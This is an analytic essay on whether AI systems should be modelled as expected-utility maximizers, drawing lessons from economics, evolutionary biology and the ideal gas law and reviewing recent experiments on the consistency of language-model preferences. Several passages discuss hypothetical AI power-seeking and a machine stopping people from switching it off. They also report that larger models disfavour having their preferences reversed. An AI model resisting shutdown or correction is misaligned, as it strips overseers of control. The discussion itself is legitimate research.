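Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates about AI on web forums, and later takes a job building language models. Such a student could plausibly pick up the rational agent model along the way, having read about Bostrom's paperclip machine before ever training a network. But the student is an illustration, and their account is meant to explain how a community maintains a broad set of moral convictions and claims about AI. Applying it to one mathematical model is a further inference. Someone could test this by comparing researchers who entered the field through its forums with others who came from university departments, to see which group relies on the model more.

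Smart and colleagues quote Ahmed and colleagues as saying that the community's proposals "have converged around a narrow set of technical solutions". Shazeda Ahmed is an author of both papers, so the quotation is not independent support for Smart and colleagues' survey.

Isolation from academia may also help explain why the model stayed in use. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. This fits the history of the completeness axiom, which philosophers had questioned for decades before Thornley checked the claims on AI forums. Isolation can't explain why the field adopted the rational agent model in the first place, because academic economists developed the model and the standard university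 textbook on AI teaches it.

Peer review doesn't guarantee that anyone examines an assumption. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers connected the loss of control with consciousness, self-awareness or some other mental state. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which underlie expected-utility maximization, don't imply any of these mental states. The expected-utility maximizer is therefore not the only idealized agent in this literature, and it may not be the least examined.

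In a comment on mistakes in AI safety, Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, criticized "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that all sufficiently capable problem-solvers will resemble animals. An animal has one body and one point of view, and descends from ancestors that had to survive in order to reproduce. AI systems could be like this but don't have to be. Drexler counts rational-agent models as anthropomorphic too, because their inventors meant them as idealized models of human actors. He is right about the history, but a model's origin doesn't determine where it applies. He also claims that the field has largely neglected other ways of organizing intelligence, though he has a stake in that claim because he had proposed one himself.

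### Reasons to keep the model

Many researchers keep the maximizer on purpose, partly because it makes problems tractable. If we drop the completeness axiom, we can describe an agent with several utility functions instead of one and say that it prefers X to Y only when all of them rank X higher. When the functions disagree, the theory doesn't predict which option the agent will choose. A more general model is more likely to be true of a given machine, but we can prove less with it. Some researchers think alignment research has relied too heavily on expected utility, and they blame the lack of an equally precise theory of weaker goal-directed systems.

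The model also stayed in use because it helps researchers reason about machines that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer usually has no reason to change its utility function, so a conclusion about what it wants today may still hold after many rewrites. If an agent is a loose collection of habits, even a correct analysis may stop applying once the agent changes itself. This is a good reason to study stable agents, but it doesn't show that only maximizers are stable. Thornley argued that an agent with preferential gaps can follow his rule without ever acting against its preferences. If so, it isn't obvious that the agent would want to fill the gaps.

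Researchers also use the maximizer as a worst case, much as the formula for a fall in a vacuum gives the shortest time a dropped object can take to reach the ground. If no sequence of actions would let a program reach the internet, then even a perfect planner can't get out, and we needn't know how well the program plans. But idealized agents don't always give a worst case. In the off-switch game, a perfectly rational person is the best case, because the robot always defers to such a person but may not defer to one who makes mistakes. A safety result proved for ideal agents therefore carries over to real ones only if somebody shows that their imperfections don't make things worse.

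Researchers can also use the model as a warning about what not to build. On AXRP, Turner drew on his own power-seeking theorems to object to maximizing an objective, and he took them as a reason to look for another kind of design. The model can serve this purpose even if it doesn't describe the systems that engineers eventually build.

### Critics and rival models

The model became entrenched even though researchers questioned it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite eight critical works published between 2018 and 2023, including one by Hadfield-Menell, who had helped to create assistance games. Grace defended coherence arguments in response to Shah's criticism of them.

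Criticism has also scored well on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Around the start of 2025, its *Coherence Arguments* page showed a score of 149 for Yudkowsky's essay, 148 for Thornley's post and 133 for Shah's. Thornley's post had 128 comments and Yudkowsky's had 81. Votes measure what readers like, and readers may admire a criticism without changing how they work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the dominant practice of alignment did not yet reflect these debates.

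Drexler had offered a rival model in 2019, in which many AI services each perform a limited task and then stop, in place of one agent with goals for the world. In drug development, one service might propose molecules, another might predict which are toxic, and a third might plan the laboratory tests, while people decide what to pursue. Such a collection could be as capable as a single agent without any part of it having a goal for the final outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this as an example of reasoning from what will be profitable rather than from what is rational. They also wrote in 2024 that most AI systems were best thought of as tools. That claim is harder to defend now, because Levine describes newer systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Companies evidently do want agents, although an agent that completes a project needn't have a utility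 function over the future of the world.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner developed in 2022, still describes an agent, but one without a single goal. It holds that reinforcement learning creates many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it. A child who has often enjoyed juice may acquire a shard that pushes towards juice when juice is nearby, and another that pushes towards playing with friends. When both are active, the child's behaviour depends on which is stronger at that moment. An agent made of shards might therefore choose differently between juice and friends in the kitchen and in the park, whereas a utility maximizer would make the same trade-off everywhere.

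Neither rival yet supports calculations like those for the off-switch game, so theorists have a respectable reason to keep using the maximizer. Forecasters can drop it more easily, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann did when they argued for concern about power-seeking. Developers would have to do much more work to replace the single number. They would have to let raters say that two replies are incomparable, find another way to fit the raters' answers, and find a way to train a language model on the result. If the idealized agent is entrenched anywhere, it is probably in how developers model the raters. That model can be wrong whether or not the trained system is a maximizer.

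## How economics, biology and physics have handled their own idealizations

Economists, biologists and physicists have all worked for decades with models they knew were false. In some cases they later found which conclusions the false assumptions had distorted, and by how much. Economists even tested whether people fit the expected-utility model that alignment researchers borrowed.

### Expected utility as a description of people

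After 1944, economists used expected utility to explain behaviour as well as to recommend it. For example, they explained why people buy insurance by supposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If a person's utility is the square root of their money, a coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as $25 for certain, so that person would accept $30 instead of the toss.

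In 1952 Maurice Allais asked colleagues to choose between gambles, and no utility curve can explain some of their choices. Leonard Savage later set out the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, shown here with prizes in dollars. Yudkowsky's money pump with a switch used a simplified version of the same gambles.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
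| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, and D to C. If we set the utility of getting nothing at 0, the first preference requires

u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.89 u($1 million)

and therefore 0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million). The second preference requires exactly the opposite.

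The table also shows the clash with the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under the axiom, the covered column should make no difference, but to many people it does, because it makes the million in option A certain.

Savage himself chose A and D when Allais asked him. After studying the tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and changed his second choice. He could reasonably correct his own choices this way, but an economist predicting what people will do can't correct their choices for them.

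The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a similar pair of choices with smaller prizes in 1979. Of 95 people, 80 percent preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Someone who maximizes expected utility would rank the two options the same way in both cases.

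They proposed prospect theory to account for such results. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also give each probability a weight that differs from it. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a gain of 4,000 is worth 1.288 times a gain of 3,000, and an 80 percent chance has a weight of 0.607. An 80 percent chance of 4,000 is then worth 0.607 × 1.288 ≈ 0.78 times as much as a certain 3,000, so people refuse the gamble. Chances of 20 and 25 percent have weights of 0.261 and 0.291. On the same scale, a 20 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.288 ≈ 0.34 and a 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29, so people prefer the larger prize.

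If the weights equal the probabilities and the reference point makes no difference, prospect theory reduces to expected utility, as van der Waals's equation reduces to the ideal gas law. But the first version could assign a higher value to a plainly worse gamble. For example, a gamble that offers a 10 percent chance of $100 and a 10 percent chance of $99 is worse than a 20 percent chance of $100. But a 10 percent chance has a weight of about 0.19, and two such weights add up to more than the weight of a 20 percent chance. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and discard such options first. The 1992 version removed the problem by weighting the chance of winning at least a given amount.

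In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility also fails for ordinary small bets. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, however rich or poor they were. If the curve of the utility function explains this, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. Since this is true at every level of wealth, dollars go on losing value at this rate, and even an infinite prize is worth no more than

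210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times the value of the person's next dollar. The person would therefore refuse to risk $2,310 on a coin toss for any prize at all. Rabin's more careful calculation brings the figure down to $1,000. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something else must explain why people refuse small bets, and prospect theory's answer is that they dislike losses.

Economists nevertheless kept the older model for many purposes. It needs only one utility curve, while prospect theory also needs a reference point and a weighting function. It is easier to use for long-term plans, and it remains a common standard for financial advice. There was also no single obvious successor. A 1982 review cited by Naudé already discussed nine variants of the theory. People also depart from the model to different degrees. John List and Michael Haigh found that professional traders made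 Allais's pair of choices less often than students did, though some traders still made it.

### The economy as one person

Macroeconomists went further and treated all the consumers in a country as a single utility-maximizing person, the representative agent. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, traced this habit to two aims. Economists wanted to derive the behaviour of the whole economy from individual choices. They also wanted their model economy to have just one equilibrium (a set of prices at which people want to buy exactly what others want to sell) and to return to it after a disturbance. They could then predict the effect of a new tax by comparing the equilibria before and after it.

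A group of people who each have consistent preferences may not behave like one consistent person. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $12 to spend on fruit. Ann buys six apples first and spends whatever is left on oranges. Ben buys six oranges first and spends whatever is left on apples. When apples cost $2 and oranges $1, they buy 9 apples and 6 oranges between them. When the prices are reversed, they buy 6 apples and 9 oranges. In each case they could have bought the other combination for $21 instead of $24. Ann and Ben are each consistent, but a single shopper who made these purchases would be choosing the first combination over the second at one set of prices and reversing that choice at the other.

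In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that little of the consistency in individuals' choices carries over to groups. They studied excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. If all consumers satisfy the textbook assumptions, total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, has a total value of zero, and depends only on relative prices. Any pattern with these three properties could come from some set of textbook consumers, provided no price gets too close to zero. An economy of perfectly rational people can therefore have many equilibria, and even a slight disturbance may move it away from some of them.

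The difficulty remains even if people are very similar. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that total excess demand can still follow any such pattern when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

Kirman also described a problem with using the representative agent to judge policies. If a new rule on borrowing to buy shares affects only some investors, the imaginary investor who matched the market before the rule may no longer match it. Michael Jerison constructed a case in which the representative agent makes exactly the choices the group makes in total but prefers situation a to situation b, although everyone in the group prefers b. This is possible because the group's total choices don't show how goods are divided among its members.

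The representative-agent assumption also misled economists about why a theory had failed. The theory was that people spend in line with their expected long-run income. Spending in the United States was smoother than the theory predicted for a single consumer, so economists proposed more elaborate accounts of how this consumer perceives changes in income. Richard Clarida instead modelled people of different ages who each followed the original theory, and their combined spending was as smooth as in the real data. Kirman pointed out that a test with a representative agent tests both the theory and the assumption that one agent can represent everyone, so if the test fails, economists can't tell which of the two is false.

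In 1992 Alan Kirman thought the representative agent deserved "a decent burial", but economists kept using it. Hoover's *The Methodology of Empirical Macroeconomics* (2001) describes graduate students whose first macroeconomics lecture began with the equations for what looked like one person's best plan over time.

The dispute became public after the 2008 financial crisis. A representative agent has nobody to borrow from, so models with only one consumer leave out the debts that turn falling house prices into bankruptcies. Robert Solow, whose test for crucial assumptions came from his work on growth, told a US congressional committee in 2010 that it made no sense to model an economy as one person carrying out a long-term plan. The economist V. V. Chari replied at the same hearing that the best recent models already included people who differ from one another. The Institute for New Economic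 Thinking's *What's Wrong with Economic Models* granted that banks had made disastrous decisions by relying on faulty statistical models, but defended models in general because they make it easier to check whether a long argument is consistent.

Chari was right that the replacement had begun before the crisis. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled people with different incomes and savings and found that the economy as a whole behaved much as it would with a single consumer, so the simplification was harmless for that question. The simplification mattered in later models of interest rates. In 2018 Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante compared the effects of a central bank's rate cut in a representative-agent model and in their own. A representative agent spends more mainly because saving earns less. In their model, many households have little cash and barely respond to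 the lower return, but they spend more once other people's spending has raised their wages.

In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv found that a representative agent who inherits the structure of people's preferences exists only if individual utility functions have a very restricted form. Economists still use the representative agent where they think differences between people matter little, but they can now use models to check when this is true.

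### Chameleon models

Paul Pfleiderer, who studies finance at Stanford, described in 2014 how a result can pass from theory into policy without anyone testing it. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014) quotes his account. A theorist publishes a "bookshelf model", which explores what follows from certain assumptions. Other people shorten "under these assumptions, X follows" to "this theorist shows that X", and some start to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon, because its supporters apply it to the world as a finding but defend it as mere theory when challenged.

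His main example is about how much banks should borrow. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $97 of borrowed money and $3 of its shareholders' money fails if it loses 4 percent of the loans. One with $20 of shareholders' money survives the same loss. Yet *High Bank Leverage, Risk Management, and Liquid-Claim Production* (DeAngelo and Stulz, 2013) presents a model in which heavy borrowing is the best choice. Customers in the model will pay extra to hold safe debt that they can use at any time, and banks manage their risks so that they can issue as much of it as possible. This may help explain why banks borrow more than other firms. Whether regulators should allow heavy borrowing depends on how safe real banks can make their debt and how their failures affect everyone else. *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* argues that the case for high borrowing depends critically on special and unrealistic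 assumptions.

Pfleiderer proposed that economists filter out such models before using them to make policy. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2014), in *カメレオン*, quotes him arguing that we already know a good deal about banks. If a model ignores factors we know to be crucial, we should give its conclusion a low prior probability. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object that economists should test these models rigorously against data instead of rejecting them in advance. This is good advice when the data exist, but Pfleiderer worries most about cases where they don't, because people will use the model before anyone can test it.

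### The best of all possible animals

Biologists often explain a trait as the best available solution to some problem the animal faces. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that their colleagues had come to assume such explanations instead of testing them. Spandrels are the tapering triangles between the arches that support a dome. Anyone who puts a dome on four arches gets four spandrels, and the artists at St Mark's in Venice filled theirs with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect designed the building around them.

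Gould and Lewontin thought many parts of animals may be like this. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up, but that wouldn't explain why they were tiny. They may have shrunk simply because the head and hind legs grew. Biologists accepted in principle that such things happen, but when one story about a trait's usefulness failed, they looked for another.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females had laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the dummy and their own mates much more the first time. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when it could still cost them offspring. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply learned to recognize the dummy. Barash could have tested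 this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

When other biologists repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the model. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species and said both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study"?

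Biologists who build optimality models replied in several ways. In *Constraints on Perfection*, Dawkins said he at first doubted that anyone believed every trait to be optimal, but then found that Lewontin himself had written in 1967 that it is virtually impossible to improve on what an organism does in its own environment. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, answered that an optimality model always includes constraints, since it identifies the best of the traits the animal could have had. Angela Potochnik argued in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that biologists can use these models without believing that selection is the only important influence on evolution.

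The encyclopedia separates three claims that people had treated as one. The first is that selection alone is enough to explain most traits. The second is that apparent design is the most important thing for biologists to explain. The third is that looking for adaptations first is an efficient way to do research, even if many traits turn out not to be adaptations. Only the first is about what animals are like, and someone can accept any of the three and reject the others.

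In *Evolution and Optimality*, Sober (1996) compared the first claim to ignoring air resistance, which works for a bowling ball but not for a feather. Biologists have to find out which of the two a given trait is more like. Heredity, for example, can stop the best trait from spreading to a whole population. Suppose the fastest zebras are the ones that inherit two different versions of a gene, one from each parent. Even if every zebra had both versions, on average half the foals would inherit two copies of the same version and run more slowly. Orzack and Sober (1994) explain in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* that biologists who use optimality models generally expect selection to overcome such obstacles for traits that matter.

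The ratio of sons to daughters gave biologists one of their best chances to check this expectation. *Beyond sex allocation* summarizes the theory, which begins with Ronald Fisher's observation that the rarer sex has an advantage. If 10 males and 30 females produce the next generation, each male has on average three times as many offspring as each female, so mothers who have sons gain more grandchildren. This pushes the ratio back towards equality. In 1967 William Hamilton considered wasps whose offspring mate with each other where they hatch. A lone mother gains nothing from extra sons, who would only compete to mate with their sisters. If n unrelated mothers lay their eggs together, the simplest version of his theory predicts that the fraction of sons will be

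(n − 1)/(2n)

The predicted share of sons is a quarter for two mothers, two fifths for five, and nearly half for a large group. For a lone mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

The prediction could easily have failed, but *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that a wide range of organisms, from malaria parasites to fig wasps, adjust their sex ratios as the theory predicts. The fit is less impressive in detail. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, note Steven Orzack's objection that many studies report only averages. If half the mothers have 10 percent sons and the rest have 40 percent, the average is the 25 percent that theory predicts for pairs of mothers, although no mother is behaving optimally.

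Wasps in the genus *Sclerodermus* clearly break the rule, since groups of many mothers still produce extremely few sons. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to explain this, based on the observation that a few mothers seem to produce most of a group's males and suppress those of the others. Biologists can check whether some mothers dominate male production separately from the sex ratio, even though Gould and Lewontin might see the explanation as another story replacing one that failed.

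Biologists have data on whether wasps are optimal, but nobody has settled whether organisms in general are, or how often selection alone is enough to explain a trait. Orzack and Sober proposed collecting many studies that compare a model based only on selection with one that includes other influences, and that check whether individuals differ in how well they fit the selection-only model. After an extensive search, they found only four analyses with the necessary information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Zhang (2022) argues that such a test is virtually impossible, because biologists have no unbiased way to choose a representative sample of traits.

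### The ideal gas

The ideal gas law is also false of every real gas, but it never caused a comparable dispute. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had measured how far real gases depart from it at different pressures and temperatures. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals explained much of the difference with his corrected equation, which for a thin gas gives approximately

PV/(nRT) ≈ 1 + (b − a/(RT)) n/V

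where *a* again measures the attraction between molecules and *b* the room they take up. The left side equals 1 for an ideal gas, so the second term on the right estimates the ideal law's error.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24.9-litre container, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of about 1 bar, and van der Waals's equation lowers this by only 0.4 percent. If we compress the gas into half a litre, the ideal law predicts 50 bar, while van der Waals's equation predicts 40, which is close to the measured value. An engineer can use such figures to decide whether the ideal law is accurate enough for a particular tank.

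Some conclusions drawn from an idealized model depend entirely on its false assumption. The temperature of an ideal gas stays the same when the gas expands through a valve, because its molecules do not attract each other and so need no energy to move apart. Most real gases cool when they expand this way at ordinary temperatures, and engineers use this cooling to liquefy air. The ideal gas model wrongly implies that this method cannot work.

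Van der Waals's equation is also inaccurate at the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. It predicts that PV/(nRT) is 0.375 there for every substance, but the measured value for carbon dioxide is about 0.27. Physicists developed better equations for these conditions but kept using the simpler ones elsewhere, because they knew how large the errors were.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

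When Omohundro and Bostrom made their forecasts, nobody had a system they could measure as physicists had measured carbon dioxide. Researchers can now test how consistently AI systems choose, but the most important forecasts concern far more capable systems. Arguing about an extreme can be legitimate. Every gas behaves more like an ideal gas as it gets thinner, and Omohundro similarly expected machines to behave more like rational agents as they improved themselves. For gases, though, physicists have measured the approach to the limit. Kirman and Koch showed that a group of almost identical people may not behave collectively like one consistent person, so being close to an ideal in one respect does not guarantee the same behaviour. Likewise, a machine whose preferences almost satisfy the axioms might behave quite differently from a maximizer. Ruling that out would require a proof that small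 departures from the axioms have small effects.

Expected utility theory describes people poorly, but this tells us less about machines than critics may hope. As Naudé notes, one way to protect the theory from experiments that contradict it is to screen out the people who break its rules, and AI researchers have in effect done this by studying agents that aren't human. People did not evolve to answer Allais's lottery questions consistently, but a developer could train a system until it did. However, developers also train language models on human writing and human judgments, which could teach a model human inconsistencies.

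Kirman's criticism is about treating many agents as one, so it applies most directly to collections of AI systems, such as Drexler's specialized services. It might also apply within a single system if, as shard theory suggests, separate influences compete to control its behavior. The comparison is weaker there because training adjusts all the parts of a network together to improve one score, while Ann and Ben have no reason to make their combined shopping consistent.

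Pfleiderer's account fits the history of the coherence argument quite well. Writers turned conditional theorems into unconditional statements about what capable agents must do, much as people say "Q shows that X" without stating the assumptions. Some answered objections by saying that every summary leaves something out. But the comparison with banks fails in two ways. Economists who ignore what we know about banks are ignoring a great deal, while nobody had comparable knowledge of advanced AI. And if a mistake could be catastrophic, even a modest probability justifies precautions. Estimating that probability still requires evidence about how people build AI systems, because a model is not evidence for its own assumptions.

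The three claims that people confused in biology have close counterparts in alignment research. A researcher may predict that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, may think that goal-directed behaviour is the most important thing to explain, or may find the maximizer a good place to start. Evidence that the model is a productive starting point does not support the prediction. Rohin Shah's demonstration that every behaviour maximizes some utility function raises a problem like the one Gould and Lewontin complained about, a theory that can't fail. Hamilton avoided that problem because he could say in advance that a wasp's choices should produce as many grandchildren as possible. We can't say as confidently what an AI system's choices should achieve, since its goals may differ from the score that developers used in training.

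Markets also differ from carbon dioxide in that publishing an equation about them can change how they behave. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will cost either $120 or $80 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing. Ignoring interest, someone who buys half a share for $50, borrowing $40 of it, will have the same $20 or nothing after repaying the loan. This takes $10 of their own money, so the option should cost $10 too. If it sells for $12, a trader can sell the option, buy the half share in the same way and keep $2 whatever happens to the share price. Traders who do this push the option's price towards the calculated $10.

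The Black-Scholes model, published in 1973, repeats this reasoning over countless tiny steps. It assumes that trading is continuous and costs nothing, and that the share's volatility never changes. Institutional Investor's *Questioning the Models That Mold Our Markets* recounts the argument of the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo that the model changed the market and became more accurate as a result. Option prices in Chicago in the early 1970s differed considerably from the formula's. Fischer Black, one of the model's inventors, sold traders printed sheets of the prices it recommended, and within a few years actual prices were much closer. Trading also became cheaper, which would have improved the fit anyway, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement the model caused. After the crash of October 1987 the fit got worse again, because traders began to charge more for options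 that protect against another crash.

Engineers could make the expected-utility model more accurate in a similar way. If they regard the rational agent as the goal of their work, as Parkes and Wellman said AI researchers do, they may reward consistent pursuit of distant results and so produce systems that fit the model. The mechanism differs because a trader who believes the formula can make money by correcting a price, while an engineer has to find training that turns a network into a maximizer. The opposite effect is also possible. If developers come to fear maximizers and adopt one of the designs that gives up completeness or continuity, future systems will fit the model less well, and forecasts of maximizers will have failed partly because people listened to them.

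## What tests of current AI systems show about the model

Engineers can tell where the ideal gas law will fail because physicists measured real gases. Researchers have begun to measure language models in a comparable way, by asking a system to choose between options thousands of times and checking whether its choices fit the axioms of rational choice.

The results are easy to misread, because a system can be consistent in several ways. If Maria always says that she would rather be fit than rich, her stated preferences are consistent. If she also goes to the gym every Tuesday, her actions are consistent, though she may go only out of habit. If the gym closes and she takes up running instead, she is pursuing fitness as a goal, because she has found another way to achieve it. A machine that stopped people from switching it off so that it could finish its work would also be pursuing a goal. Most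 experiments so far have measured stated preferences. A language model's "preference" in these experiments is a tendency to choose one option over another, and implies nothing about feelings.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the reader receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which state each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question many times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

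They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 92 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger systems.

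Larger systems also had fewer circular preferences. A system that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest systems produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100. In more capable systems, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes.

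This is good evidence for a weak version of Omohundro's forecast. The systems did become more like rational agents as they improved, although developers improved them by ordinary training and the systems did not rewrite themselves. The evidence on the systems' preferences is more mixed. Larger systems gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences, much as Omohundro expected of a machine that protects its utility function. But they were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with size. Mazeika and colleagues add that the result about reversed preferences does not show that present systems resist being changed.

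The method cannot show whether a system's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a system with no view about parrots and property rights still had to answer "A" or "B". To detect a preferential gap, we have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changes, as in the example of the dollar added to the Fabergé egg.

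### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran an experiment of this kind. They reasoned that a system that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika's list, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and kept the 100 sets that passed their checks. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As a statement improves, the share of comparisons it wins should never fall.

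Across 16 language model configurations, that share never fell in an average of 59.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 80.1 percent, with reasoning switched on, meaning it wrote out its thinking before answering. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the same systems to compare two versions of one statement directly, the systems chose the better one 97 percent of the time, so the failures did not come from confusion about which version was better.

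The test is strict because one small dip in any of the six steps from worst to best counts as a failure. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of going the wrong way, about 60 percent of cases would pass. But a system that rejected every version of a statement would also pass, because its share of wins would stay at zero. This partly explains Opus 4.6's high score, since its share of wins changed little from one version to the next. A high score can therefore mean either stable values or indifference to the improvement.

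Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise in consistency with size, as the results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show.

| GPT-5.4 version | Cases passed without reasoning | Cases passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but GLM-4.5, a Chinese system, fell from 79.5 percent to 70.7 percent when it reasoned. The disagreement with *Utility Engineering* about size may be smaller than it looks, because a utility function can fit choices among a fixed list of outcomes and still fail once the outcomes change.

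A stricter standard requires the sizes of preferences to agree, as well as their order. If an AI assistant says that its user would pay $60 for a chair and $40 for a lamp, it should also say that $20 would make up for getting the lamp instead of the chair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such answers in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can summarize them faithfully. Their result is about a system's estimates of what a person wants, so it matters most for developers who plan to have an assistant act on those estimates. It is weaker evidence about any preferences of the system's own.

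### The order in which the options appear

Investment choices make a cleaner test because some options are better than others by any standard. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 systems to pick a portfolio, given only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. All 12 scored a perfect 1.000 for preferring a portfolio with higher return and lower risk. Eleven scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

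The systems did much worse on a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. A system that picks portfolio A three times as often as B should still do so when a plainly worse portfolio C becomes available. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 systems. Buchanan and Foster call this the weakest result, but 11 of the 12 systems scored even lower when the two portfolios were identical. They should have chosen each half the time, but GPT-4o nearly always chose by position and scored 0.009. That habit does no harm when the options are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it can decide the outcome when they are merely close.

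Every system was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Take a safe portfolio with μ = 6 and σ = 10, and a risky one with μ = 12 and σ = 30. For the smaller Qwen 3 system they tested, β is 0.0031, which makes the safe portfolio worth 5.6 and the risky one 8.8. For Ministral 3, β is 0.0114, and the values are 4.4 and 0.1. The two systems would give the same client opposite advice. Buchanan and Foster also trained one system to a chosen β and found that its choices matched the target closely. Developers can therefore make a system fit an expected-utility formula in a narrow area if they want to.

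Before testing transitivity, Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and combined the results to remove the effect of position. This is sensible if we want to know what a system prefers apart from its habits. But Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that such averaging can also make inconsistent choices look consistent.

Researchers gave five language models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which makes 21 pairs. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in two orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 of the 60, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles, whereas random choices would do so about once in 416 sets. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking decisively, with a probability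 of at least 0.9 on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

A ranking may reasonably change with severity, because a grave betrayal can be worse than a trivial unfairness, but it should not depend on which description comes first. Yet in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each system's answers over all the sets, four of the five systems looked perfectly transitive and ranked the principles nearly the same way. These invented numbers illustrate how that can happen.

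| Probability of choosing | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
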